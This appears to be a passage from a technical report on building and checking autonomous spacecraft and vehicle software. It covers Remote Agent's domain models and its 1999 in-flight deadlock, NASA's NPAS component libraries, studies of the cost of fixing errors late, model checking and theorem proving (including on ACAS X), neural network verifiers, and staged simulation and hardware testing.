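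The team also had little opportunity to learn anything that would have changed the models. When Remote Agent became an experiment, the project told the team to minimize contact with the flight team. The two teams settled the software interface in late 1997 and then had no significant contact until February 1999. The stable period falls almost entirely within this gap, and the adjustments began when communication resumed. Some of the stability may therefore have come from isolation rather than good modelling.

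The team's problem reports from April 1997 to April 1999 give a less flattering picture. They include bugs, requests for changes and a few reminders:

| Part of the system | Problem reports |
|---|---|
| Planner | 233 |
| Executive | 100 |
| Diagnosis engine | 85 |
| Interfaces, simulator and everything else | 162 |
| Total | 580 |

About 45% of the planner's problem reports, or roughly 105, concerned its model. Fewer than 10% concerned the planning engine, and the last of those dates from September 1998. Putting the mission's details into a model had kept the engine fairly free of problems, but it also meant that many problems appeared in the model.

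Many of the planner's late problems emerged in the last four months, after formal testing had ended. In most of them, the planner worked correctly but ran out of time before it found a plan. Its tests had assumed that a turn would take at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. The project had also replaced a six-day flight scenario with a two-day one, which removed the slack between activities. As a result, the planner had to abandon partial plans and try again more often, which exposed weaknesses in its search. A planner can fail even if every rule in its model is true, because the time it needs depends on how the rules combine.

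Retesting then limited what the team could do about such problems. An edit might take minutes, but engineers had to check that it had not broken another part of the model. Bernard and colleagues report that they could not encode late changes in spacecraft requirements and procedures because each one required too much retesting. In some cases they left the model unchanged and added an operating rule to keep the spacecraft out of the situation the change would have addressed. By then, a board was reviewing all proposed fixes and had become more reluctant to approve them.

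The team worked around this when the project made a late change to how the camera was used. In March 1999, because of concerns about temperature, the project decided that Remote Agent should not switch the camera off after each use. The experiment already included a simulated fault in which the camera's switch stuck on. The team extended this fault to cover the whole two-day scenario, so Remote Agent could never turn the camera off. The project also wanted to limit thrusting to about 12 hours, and the team achieved that by changing the goals.

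Changing goals was much faster than changing models. After a timing fault interrupted the flight experiment, the team designed, built and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight in about ten hours. The project accepted the scenario but rejected a software patch for the fault because the patch had not been tested enough. The benefit of early encoding was clearest when the spacecraft needed a new plan that the existing model already covered.

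### Component libraries: NASA's Platform for Autonomous Systems

One way to reduce the cost of writing models is to write the common parts once and reuse them. NASA's Stennis Space Center, which tests rocket engines in Mississippi, has been developing software for this since 2004. The software is now called the NASA Platform for Autonomous Systems (NPAS), and Stennis has tried it in orbit on a commercial satellite, LizzieSat-1.

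NPAS runs on G2, a commercial programming environment. *Model-Based Systems Engineering, Real-Time Operations, and Autonomy* (Figueroa, Underwood and Armstrong) explains that an engineer builds a model in NPAS by selecting components such as batteries, wires and switches from a library and connecting them in a diagram that resembles the system's real schematic. NPAS then creates the domain model from the diagram, including the connections between components. To model the camera, an engineer would place a power supply, a switch, two sensors and a camera in the diagram and draw the wires between them.

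The library also describes how classes of component behave and fail. In *NASA Platform for Autonomous Systems (NPAS)*, Figueroa, Underwood and colleagues give the example of a leak. When closed valves isolate a section of pipe, the pressure inside should stay constant. If it changes abnormally, the cause may be a leak in any component of that section or through one of the closed valves. An engineer writes this rule once for all isolated sections. NPAS then uses the diagram and the list of closed valves to work out where the rule applies.

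These rules can link a small fault to a large consequence. Figueroa (2023), in *Autonomy Technologies for Systems of a Moon Base*, describes a power controller that fails open and cuts off the current. This can disable the equipment the controller supplies, and in turn a part that a critical subsystem needs. Losing that subsystem during the climb to orbit is grounds for aborting the mission. NPAS generates the chain of causes for whichever controller has failed, so engineers don't have to draw a separate chain for each one.

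A shared model can also make later changes easier. When an engineer adds a sensor to the diagram, the sensor automatically appears in the menus that operators use to write procedures. If the diagrams, fault tables and operator screens were separate, someone would have to update each one and might forget one.

Encoding domain knowledge early can reasonably be expected to save time and money, but the developers' statements about savings are not measurements. NASA advertises the "rapid creation" of autonomous systems with NPAS, and a separate NASA description lists long-term cost savings and shorter delivery times under "Anticipated Benefits". In slides, Figueroa infers the saving from reuse, calling the component libraries "reusable software, thus cost effective". Kirshner, Figueroa and Underwood (2025) write in *Implementing Artificial Thinking Autonomy with Model-Based Systems Engineering*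 that developers can quickly add new kinds of system to the platform, but their own design is still conceptual. Measuring a saving would require recording the hours spent, including on testing, for comparable systems built with and without the library.

For flight software reuse more generally, NASA slides (2023) give a "conservative estimate" of about 50% savings from the agency's core Flight System, a set of reusable programs for spacecraft. The estimate appears to come from a commercial cost model rather than the accounts of finished missions. The core Flight System also comes with tests, design documents and user guides, so a project that adopts it saves work on these as well as on code.

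NPAS has not removed the need for specialists either. Bernard and colleagues hoped that spacecraft experts would write the models themselves, but in a contract notice that SAM Daily (2021) reproduced, NASA asked for at least five years' experience creating and updating NPAS domain models and component libraries. Reuse also carries a risk, because a mistake in the library's description of a valve affects every valve in every model that uses it. NASA still lists safety-certified autonomous systems as "in development" among the platform's features.

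### Do errors cost more to fix later?

The argument for early encoding relies on a more general belief that the longer an error remains in a project, the more it costs to correct. A mistaken sentence in a requirement may lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, and to tests and manuals that repeat the mistake. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) asked software professionals about 11 common beliefs of this kind. Respondents agreed most strongly that late requirements errors are expensive, although only 16 people rated that belief.

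NASA's best-known figures come from Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*. They estimated the cost of correcting a requirements error in a project such as a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. They used three methods: adding up the costs of individual corrections, breaking down total project costs, and working down from a hypothetical project. Menzies and colleagues instead measured how long developers took to fix errors in 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014. Their results for requirements errors look very different:

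| When the team finds the error | Stecklein and colleagues: relative cost | Menzies and colleagues: median minutes per error |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 12–13 |
| Design | 3–8 | 9–10 |
| Building or coding | 7–16 | 10–13 |
| Integration and system testing | 21–78 | 24–33 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 | Not measured |

In the software projects, the typical fix took no longer during coding than during the requirements phase. It took two to three times as long during integration and system testing, but the times varied so much that this increase was not statistically significant. The only significant rise among the combinations of phases that Menzies and colleagues examined was for errors made in planning, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing (tests of individual pieces of code).

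Menzies and colleagues also found that most publications repeating the belief traced back to one 1981 book, whose data came from large projects of the 1970s. Stecklein and colleagues had listed nine earlier estimates, but only the one from that book was based on data from real projects. Several of the others were made-up examples. The nine estimates for errors found in testing average 177 times the original cost, largely because of a single figure of 1,000 that came with no data. Without it, the average falls to 74.

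This is a good reason to distrust the literature that Stecklein and colleagues cited, but it doesn't refute their own estimates, which they made separately. Their wide ranges are a bigger concern. If an error found in operation can cost anywhere from 29 to over 1,500 times as much, a manager can justify almost any early investment by choosing a convenient figure.

The 171 projects are limited as evidence about spacecraft. Half lasted 61 days or less, and the median team had six people. They included 19 aviation projects and 15 for medical devices, but many others concerned banking or consumer software, and only two involved embedded systems. All the teams planned, reviewed and logged their work using the Team Software Process, which was developed by the employer of two of the paper's four authors. Teams that review their work this carefully may catch the worst errors before they spread. The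 data also end before delivery, so they can't show what an error costs once a system is in use.

The statistical result also concerns only dramatic increases, in which fixing an error in a late phase takes longer than in all the earlier phases combined. Menzies and colleagues can rule out such an increase for the typical error in projects like theirs, but not a doubling. Fix times also grew more for the slowest fixes than for typical ones. The slowest tenth of requirements errors took at least 42 minutes to fix in a requirements review, compared with at least 126 minutes in system testing.

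Estimates of how much more it costs to fix a defect late vary widely. Menzies and colleagues cite NASA data in which some non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. In a missile defence system with a million lines of code, design changes took about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing. But participants from IBM and Toshiba reported that on large projects a defect found after delivery cost 117 and 137 times as much as an early one. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo's *True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming* summarise two later studies. In one, the cost rose to about 7 times the original by the testing phase, and in the other it rose to about 25 times.

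The size and type of project probably explain much of the variation. A developer can correct a small web application and rerun its tests the same afternoon. A spacecraft team may have to wait for a test bench, repeat weeks of tests and ask other teams to check the effects on their equipment. Menzies and colleagues count the working time spent finding, fixing and checking an error. This is a fair measure of effort, but it leaves out time spent waiting.

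If a spacecraft has to launch on a particular date, the most expensive part of a technical problem can be the delay it causes. In June 2022, NASA announced that Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, would miss its launch period that year because the flight software and its testing equipment had arrived late. Engineers had found and fixed a compatibility problem with the simulators, but they didn't have enough time left to finish testing. Psyche launched in October 2023, and its planned arrival slipped from 2026 to 2029. Fixing the simulators may have taken modest effort, but the delay kept a whole mission team employed for longer.

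Psyche shows the value of having software and testbeds ready early, regardless of how engineers write the software, but it doesn't show that a domain model would have helped.

### When early encoding pays for itself

A team can estimate whether a domain model is worth its cost by dividing the early effort by the saving on each late change:

number of changes to break even = early effort ÷ (cost of a change without the model − cost with it)

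Suppose the developers of the driverless shuttle would spend 24 person-months on encoding its equipment, route and rules. Without a model, a late change would cost 1.5 person-months. With the model it costs 0.5, so each change saves 1 person-month and the model pays for itself after 24 changes. But if every edit forces the team to repeat most of its tests, the cost of a change might be 1.1 person-months. The saving is then only 0.4, and the team needs 60 changes to break even. All these figures are invented, as are the two alternatives in the last rows of the table:

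| Case | Early effort (person-months) | Cost per change with the model | Saving per change | Changes to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little retesting | 24 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 24 |
| Heavy retesting | 24 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Heavy retesting, half the encoding effort | 12 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 30 |
| Cheaper retesting | 24 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 30 |

Halving the encoding effort helps as much here as reducing the effort per change from 1.1 to 0.7 person-months. A component library might halve the encoding effort. So might a language model that drafts entries from equipment handbooks, unless experts spend the time saved finding its mistakes. Neither would reduce the effort of retesting. To do that, the team would need automated tests and a way to tell which results an edit could affect. Bernard and colleagues asked for such tools after their experience with late changes.

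Sixty late changes is a plausible number for a complex system. Remote Agent's team filed 91 problem reports in the four months before the flight, although many did not concern the models. But the calculation should include only the changes that a team actually makes. If retesting is so slow that the team restricts the system's operation instead of making a change, the model saves nothing on that change, and the restriction has its own cost.

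The calculation also weights every person-month equally. That may be close enough for the shuttle, since work that runs a month late delays the launch by roughly a month. For a spacecraft with a fixed launch period, a person-month is much easier to spare two years before launch than in the final weeks, when there may be no time left for the work. Early encoding could then be worthwhile even if it didn't reduce total effort, as long as it moved enough work away from the end.

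## Proving properties of models, code and neural networks

Once engineers have a requirement written as a formula and a machine-readable model of the system, a computer can check whether the model meets the requirement before any hardware exists. Formal verification usually relies on either model checkers, which search every state the model can reach, or theorem provers, which help a person prove that the property holds. Neither approach works well for neural networks, so researchers have developed separate methods for them.

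### How a model checker works

A model consists of states, which are snapshots of everything relevant at one moment, and transitions, which are the possible steps from one state to another. Take two tasks that share a computer. The second task signals the first when it has news, then sleeps until it gets an answer. The first task checks for news. If there is some, it answers. If there is none, it goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. This small model has seven reachable states:

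| State | First task | Second task | Unread news? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About to check | About to signal | No | 2, 3 |
| 2 | Has decided to sleep | About to signal | No | 4, 5 |
| 3 | About to check | Asleep | Yes | 6 |
| 4 | Asleep | About to signal | No | 6 |
| 5 | Has decided to sleep | Asleep | Yes | 7 |
| 6 | About to answer | Asleep | Yes | 1 |
| 7 | Asleep | Asleep | Yes | None |

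The checker also needs a property, which here is that at least one task can always take another step. The checker starts in state 1, follows every transition, and records the states it has visited so that it doesn't loop forever. State 7 violates the property because it is a deadlock, in which each task is asleep and waiting for the other.

The checker then prints the path that led there, 1 → 2 → 5 → 7, as a counterexample. On this path, the first task finds no news and decides to sleep. The second task signals before the first is asleep, so the signal has no effect. The first task then goes to sleep based on an outdated decision.

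The usual remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. If checking and falling asleep become a single step, state 1 leads only to states 3 and 4, so the tasks can no longer reach states 2, 5 and 7. A second search finds four states, none of them stuck. This proves the property for this model because the search covered every state the tasks can reach.

An ordinary test would reveal the fault only if the computer switched tasks between the check and the sleep. Testers rarely control when the switch happens, whereas the model checker tries both orders every time.

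Model checking is difficult because the number of states can be very large. Ten independent components with seven states each have 7^10, or 282,475,249, joint states. Some checkers reduce the work by skipping orders of events that don't affect the result. Symbolic checkers go further by using logical formulas to handle whole sets of states at once. This suits domain models, which allow many behaviours at each step. Pecheur reports an experiment on a small planning model of a robot in which the symbolic checker SMV took 0.05 seconds, while two checkers that list states one by one took about 30 seconds.

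NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University also built a translator that converts Livingstone's diagnosis models into SMV's language. Engineers at Kennedy Space Center used it on a model of a plant for making rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere. They checked that the plant could reach normal operation and recover from failures. SMV took less than a minute, partly because every state was at most three transitions from the start. The translator can also generate checks for contradictions, such as a component mode with two transitions that apply at the same time and lead to different modes.

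### The Remote Agent deadlock

The seven-state model is a simplified version of the fault that stopped Remote Agent in flight. The software took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 Pacific time on Monday 17 May 1999. Around 7:00 the next morning, the team realised that Remote Agent had not ended a period of engine thrust as planned. Its executive had stalled, although the rest of the software and the spacecraft were working normally. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then stopped the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives complete. They had found the cause by late afternoon.

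Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code with the names changed. Each event had a counter that increased whenever a task signalled it. Before waiting for an event, a task compared the counter with the value it remembered, and waited only if the two were equal. The deadlock needed these steps in this order:

1. The first task found that the counter for event 1 had not changed and decided to wait.
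2. Before it began waiting, the other task signalled event 1. The counter increased, but the signal woke nobody.
3. The first task began to wait for event 1, which had already happened.
4. The other task waited for event 2, which the first task would send only after waking.

The counter was meant to prevent missed events, but it protected only those that arrived before the check. A critical section around the check and the wait would also have protected events that arrived between them.

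The fault had never appeared in thousands of runs on the ground, or in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. Even 3,000 independent runs will miss a fault 74% of the time if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each run. The fault may also have been more or less likely on the testbed than on the spacecraft, because task switching depends on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing, and these can differ between the two.

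The Deep Space 1 project decided not to send the team's patch before the new six-hour scenario, partly because of the lack of testing. Bernard and colleagues also cite experience on the ground, which suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours.

The argument from ground experience was weak, since the same experience had given no warning of a deadlock on the first day of flight. But caution about the patch made sense, because a mistake in it could have had any symptom, while the old fault's symptom was known. The team had also prepared a procedure that would achieve most of the remaining objectives if the old fault recurred, and the project could disable the whole experiment with one command. On Friday 21 May, the new scenario ran with the fault still in the code, and the tasks did not deadlock again.

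### What SPIN had found two years earlier

Researchers at Ames had already found the same mistake in another part of the executive. In April and May 1997, they used SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs, to analyse how the executive's tasks shared the spacecraft. A task that needs the camera on must lock that condition so that no other task can switch the camera off. A background program called a daemon sleeps until a lock or the spacecraft's recorded state changes, then checks that the locks still match the recorded state.

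The researchers checked two properties. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must stop. The work uncovered five errors:

| Errors | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | The daemon could interrupt a task that was about to release a lock, and the lock stayed in place |
| 3 | Tasks could carry on after a condition they relied on had failed. In one case, the condition failed just after the daemon had decided to sleep, so the daemon missed it |
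| 1 | Some code ran twice, which wasted time but did no harm |

The daemon's error has the same pattern as the later deadlock. Remote Agent's programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors without the model checker, and the work also exposed a major design flaw.

SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took at most 20 seconds. Turning about 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model took much longer. Havelund and colleagues put this at 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, while Pecheur gives about 1.5 work-months. The researchers used their judgement to decide what to leave out and did not prove that the simpler model preserved every error in the code, so it could have hidden some. However, every error they found in the model was also in the Lisp code.

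The group did not catch the fault that later stopped the spacecraft because programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 study had ended. In addition, the study was meant to evaluate the technique, and the group had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive.

After the deadlock, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames group the source code and challenged them to find the fault. On Friday afternoon, some of the group began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they gave these to colleagues without saying where they thought the fault was. By Sunday morning the colleagues had written a small model in Java. Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN, which found the deadlock.

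The weekend's work was impressive, but it is not clear evidence that model checking alone would have found the fault before launch. The group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. The subsystem contained 10,000 lines of Lisp, according to Lowry in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*. People read the code to narrow the search, and the model checker then confirmed what they suspected.

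The effort of modelling led the group to build a new version of Java PathFinder that checks compiled Java programs directly. Lowry reports that the amount of code one person could analyse in a day rose from 30 lines in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002. At those rates, a 10,000-line subsystem would have taken one person 333 days in 1997 and ten days in 2002. Remote Agent was written in Lisp, however, so it would still have needed translation.

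Model checking also found a fault in a Honeywell aircraft operating system that was supposed to guarantee each program its share of processor time. US regulators require tests of critical flight software to exercise the code's decisions thoroughly, but Honeywell worried that even tests with full coverage would not guarantee the time shares. It already knew of one error that testing had missed. The Ames group, which had no details of that error, found a subtle error in how the system managed time.

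### Theorem proving and ACAS X

A model checker that lists states needs a finite number of them, but a vehicle's speed and position vary continuously. With a theorem prover, a person states the assumptions and the property to be proved, and the software checks each step of the proof and fills in routine steps.

Suppose the driverless shuttle brakes at a constant rate *b* for a person who is standing still. Let *d* be the shuttle's distance to the person and *v* its speed. The claim is that if *d* is greater than *v*²/(2*b*) when braking starts, the shuttle stops before it reaches the person.

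The proof uses the spare distance, *s* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). During braking, *d* shrinks at the rate *v*. Since *v* itself falls at the rate *b*, the term *v*²/(2*b*) also shrinks at the rate *v*. The two changes cancel, so *s* stays constant. It was positive at the start, so it is still positive when *v* reaches zero, and at that point it equals *d*.

This short argument covers every speed, distance and braking rate, which no list of test cases could do. A condition that stays true throughout, such as "*s* is positive", is called an invariant, and finding a suitable one is often the hard part of a proof. This proof depends on the brakes delivering at least *b* and on the person not stepping forward.

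Researchers used the same approach on ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for aircraft. The version for airliners tells pilots to climb, to descend, or to avoid one or the other. It chooses its advice using a very large table of scores that an optimisation program calculated in advance, so reviewers have no short set of rules to read.

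Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, wrote equations for the motion of two aircraft and worked out, for each piece of advice, the positions and speeds from which it is safe. With the theorem prover KeYmaera, they proved that a pilot who follows the advice from inside this region avoids a near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They could then compare the table with the proven regions instead of proving it correct line by line.

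The comparison covered about 649 billion table states, and in about 15 billion of them (2.3%) the table's advice fell outside the safe region. One kind of counterexample was an instruction not to climb that would lead to a near collision unless the system corrected it. ACAS X updates its advice continually, so many such cases need not end in a near collision. The researchers therefore also proved a less strict property, that the advice is safe for a short time and allows later advice to prevent the collision.

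These proofs assume that the pilot responds within a set delay and manoeuvres hard enough, and that the other aircraft keeps to a simple path. Even so, they were useful because they gave the developers specific encounters to examine, rather than only showing that the table was imperfect.

### Choosing between them

In Pecheur's comparison, a theorem prover can establish very general results, but its user needs expertise and a lot of time. A model checker runs automatically once a model exists, but its result covers only that model, so a property that holds with four components may fail with five.

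Model checking is usually the better choice for verifying how tasks interact, how modes switch and whether a domain model is consistent. Theorem proving suits continuous motion and designs that must work for any number of components. It also suits a reasoning engine, because many projects can share one proof of its central algorithm. For systems like Remote Agent, Pecheur proposes that the engine's developers prove the engine correct and that each project check its own domain model.

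Even with a correct engine and a correct model, a system may fail to produce an answer, as happened when Remote Agent's planner timed out. Pecheur therefore suggests running the real engine in a simulator while a program systematically varies faults and the order of events. This covers fewer cases than model checking but tests the engine's actual behaviour.

### Neural networks: the case of ACAS Xu

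ACAS Xu, the family's version for uncrewed aircraft, advises turns to the left or right. Its table took up about 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so developers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Engineers could look up entries in the original table, but nobody had checked the networks' outputs between the training points.

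Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network gives a score to each of five options, which are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The option with the lowest score becomes the new advice. Each network has six layers of 50 units between its inputs and outputs, which gives it about 13,300 adjustable numbers.

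The 300 units use a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. If someone fixes which units are passing their input on and which are producing zero, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard methods can solve it. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended a standard method for linear problems so that it splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. They checked ten properties, including these:

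| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
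| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was weak left, the advice is weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The 35 counterexamples in the second row would make an aircraft turn unnecessarily, which is a nuisance but not a direct cause of collision. They also come from an extreme of the input range. "Distant and much slower" meant that the other aircraft was at least 55,948 feet away and moving at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself was moving at 1,145 feet per second or more. Few drones fly that fast, which is about 350 metres per second, or roughly the speed of sound. Before retraining a network because of such a counterexample, a team should check whether it lies inside their system's operating domain.

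The proofs for approaching aircraft are more relevant to safety, but they too are limited. They show that the network gives some warning, but not whether the turn it recommends is enough to avoid a collision.

### Calculating bounds

Many verifiers work with ranges of values instead of individual cases. They start with the range of each input and calculate how far each later value can go. Consider a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1:

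*y* = ReLU(2*x* − 1) + ReLU(1 − *x*)

The aim is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Since 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second has the same range. Adding the upper limits gives *y* ≤ 2, which is true but doesn't prove the claim.

The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two terms as unrelated. The first can reach 1 only when *x* is 1, and the second only when *x* is 0. Splitting the input range at 0.5 restores some of this connection:

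| Range of *x* | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | At most 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | At most 1.5 |

Both halves satisfy *y* ≤ 1.5, so the proof is complete. This method, called branch and bound, splits a case, calculates bounds for each part, and splits again wherever the bounds are too loose. If the verifier finds an input that breaks the property, it reports that input as a counterexample. For example, *x* = 0 is a counterexample to the claim *y* ≤ 0.9 because it gives *y* = 1.

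A tighter bound can make splitting unnecessary. Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, ReLU(2*x* − 1) is never above the line *x*, and the second ReLU equals 1 − *x* because 1 − *x* is never negative there. So *y* is at most *x* + (1 − *x*), which is 1 because keeping *x* in the formula lets the two *x* terms cancel. The tool α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound, and uses graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

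### What verifiers can do in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank 13 tools, with Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. The field is growing, since only eight teams had taken part the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks, alongside much larger image classifiers.

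The organisers nevertheless describe neural network verification as an open problem. In their scoring, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and scores nothing if it runs out of time.

Rounding can make it difficult to decide which tool is right. Many verifiers assume exact real numbers, but the network runs with limited precision. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers could not use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a limit still depend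 on how a particular computer runs the network. A team that needs *y* ≤ 1.5 can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit, with a margin larger than the rounding error.

For image networks, the property to be proved is itself hard to state. For example, nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. A common choice is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel of a particular picture changes slightly. A proof of local robustness covers an enormous number of similar pictures, but it doesn't show that the network recognises pedestrians. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that safety requirements concern objects, positions and movements, while a network's input consists of pixels.

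Checking a network by itself also leaves out the vehicle it steers, whose movement changes the network's next input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) treats these neural network control systems as a separate class of problem, with its own category in the annual ARCH-COMP competition. The verifier has to calculate a region that contains every position the vehicle could be in after one step, then start the next step from that region. Small overestimates compound, so if each step made the region 10% too wide, it would be about 117 times too wide after 50 steps.

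In these closed-loop problems, the main obstacle may be the equations for the vehicle or other controlled equipment rather than the network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a verifier called CLIPPER on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks and finds that most of the error in its bounds comes from these equations. On a benchmark with a simple wheeled vehicle and a network of 500 units, the analysis began with only seven units that could either pass their input on or output zero. Splitting units into these two cases therefore never helped, and CLIPPER worked on the vehicle's equations instead.

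That is encouraging for small controllers, and these experiments ran on a single workstation. The paper's image experiments needed 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. The results also concern benchmark problems, so they do not overturn Hobbs and colleagues' view that proof is still impractical for complex spacecraft control. In another line of work, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies a successor of the theorem prover used for ACAS X to neural controllers for cars.

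Formal proofs are even less feasible for large language models and other foundation models. Zheng and colleagues recommend not letting such models control the system directly. Instead, the large model turns what it perceives into an explicit description of the scene, and engineers verify the smaller components that use this description. They acknowledge that errors in perception carry over into the description. For example, a planner proven to behave correctly can still steer into a cyclist who is missing from its list of objects.

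### The model and the world

The most common objection to formal verification is that a proof covers a model and not the world. The loss of Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows how serious that gap can be. The lander was supposed to shut off its engine when a sensor in one of its legs detected the ground. Lowry explains that the legs jolted as they unfolded about 1.5 km up, and the designers had not realised that this could trigger the sensors. The software stored the signal. When it began checking for touchdown 30 metres above the surface, it most probably found the stored signal and shut off the engine.

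A team could have proved that the engine shuts off only after a sensor reports contact, and the lander would still have crashed. To expose the fault, the team would have needed an environment model in which a leg sensor can trigger early.

Model checking can be useful even when it doesn't prove that a system is correct. Pecheur notes that some people call it a falsification method, because it is better at showing that a system is wrong than that it is right. Engineers can compare a counterexample with the real program, as they did with the errors that SPIN found. If the counterexample is impossible in the real system, the model needs correcting. However, a search that finds no counterexample doesn't show that the real system is free of errors, because the model may have left out something that matters.

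Checking the program itself removes one source of doubt, since nobody has to translate the code by hand, but engineers must still model the program's environment. Lowry points out that a model checker needs a closed system, so the simulated environment must be able to produce every stimulus the real one might. Farrell and colleagues still count modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main challenges in verifying autonomous systems.

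Defenders of proof can argue that tests and simulations also rest on assumptions about the world, and that people building a formal model at least have to write theirs down. The shuttle's proof assumes a minimum braking rate *b*, which engineers can measure on a wet road and a monitor can check during operation. This works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. The Mars Polar Lander team would have had to think of the jolt, or else allow for faulty sensor readings in the model regardless of their cause.

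Remote Agent's second flight supports the same lesson, though this time the error turned out to be harmless. During the six-hour scenario, a message carrying an important sensor value from the flight software was lost, and Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. The team never found out why the message was lost. Proving that the executive's tasks could not deadlock would not have prevented the error, but a model in which any message could vanish at any time might have revealed the weakness before launch, even if no one knew what could cause the loss. Bernard and colleagues identify resending the sensor values at regular intervals as a simple remedy.

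## Testing in simulation and on real hardware

A proof covers only what its model includes, so a team still has to test the finished software with a real processor, real sensors and real delays. Teams usually do this in stages, replacing one more simulated part with the real one at each stage. The tests become more realistic but slower, and the equipment becomes harder to book.

### From a desktop computer to flight

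Hobbs and colleagues describe the stages of testing for a spacecraft. A driverless shuttle would go through similar stages, with a closed track instead of the robotics laboratory.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | The decision-making software | Poor decisions, unsuitable success criteria, and rare combinations that take thousands of runs to find |
| Detailed simulation | The same software, with models that engineers have checked against vehicle data | Unexpected interactions between subsystems, and motors that reach their limits |
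| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | Late answers, mismatched messages, and errors in turning decisions into commands |
| Hardware in the loop | The flight computer, control electronics, and some sensors and motors | Faulty connections, and the effects of imperfect equipment |
| Robotic emulation | A mock-up that moves in a laboratory | How the software copes with camera images and physical noise |
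| Operation | Everything | Whatever the earlier stages missed |

In robotic emulation, an arm moves the mock-up along a path that a simulation calculates, usually at a reduced scale. If one metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in orbit, a one-centimetre error in the arm's position becomes a 10-metre error in orbit. Software that still works despite such errors is probably robust, but the test is a poor measure of how accurate the software will be in flight.

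Hobbs and colleagues want closed-loop tests at every stage, including on the flight processor. Tests with recorded data can miss faults that closed-loop tests would reveal. In a hypothetical example, a satellite points 10° away from its target. Once a second, its controller reads the pointing error and orders a turn to cancel it, but each reading is a second old. An engineer who feeds the controller a recorded error of 10° sees it order the correct 10° turn and approves the software. In a closed-loop test, the next reading would still show the 10° error from before the turn, so the controller would order a second 10° turn and the satellite would overshoot its target.

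In a closed loop, the first turn removes the error. The next reading still shows the old 10°, so the controller turns the satellite again and leaves it 10° off in the other direction. The pointing error then repeats the cycle 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 indefinitely. If the controller waits two seconds between commands, each reading reflects the previous turn, and the satellite stays on target after the first one.

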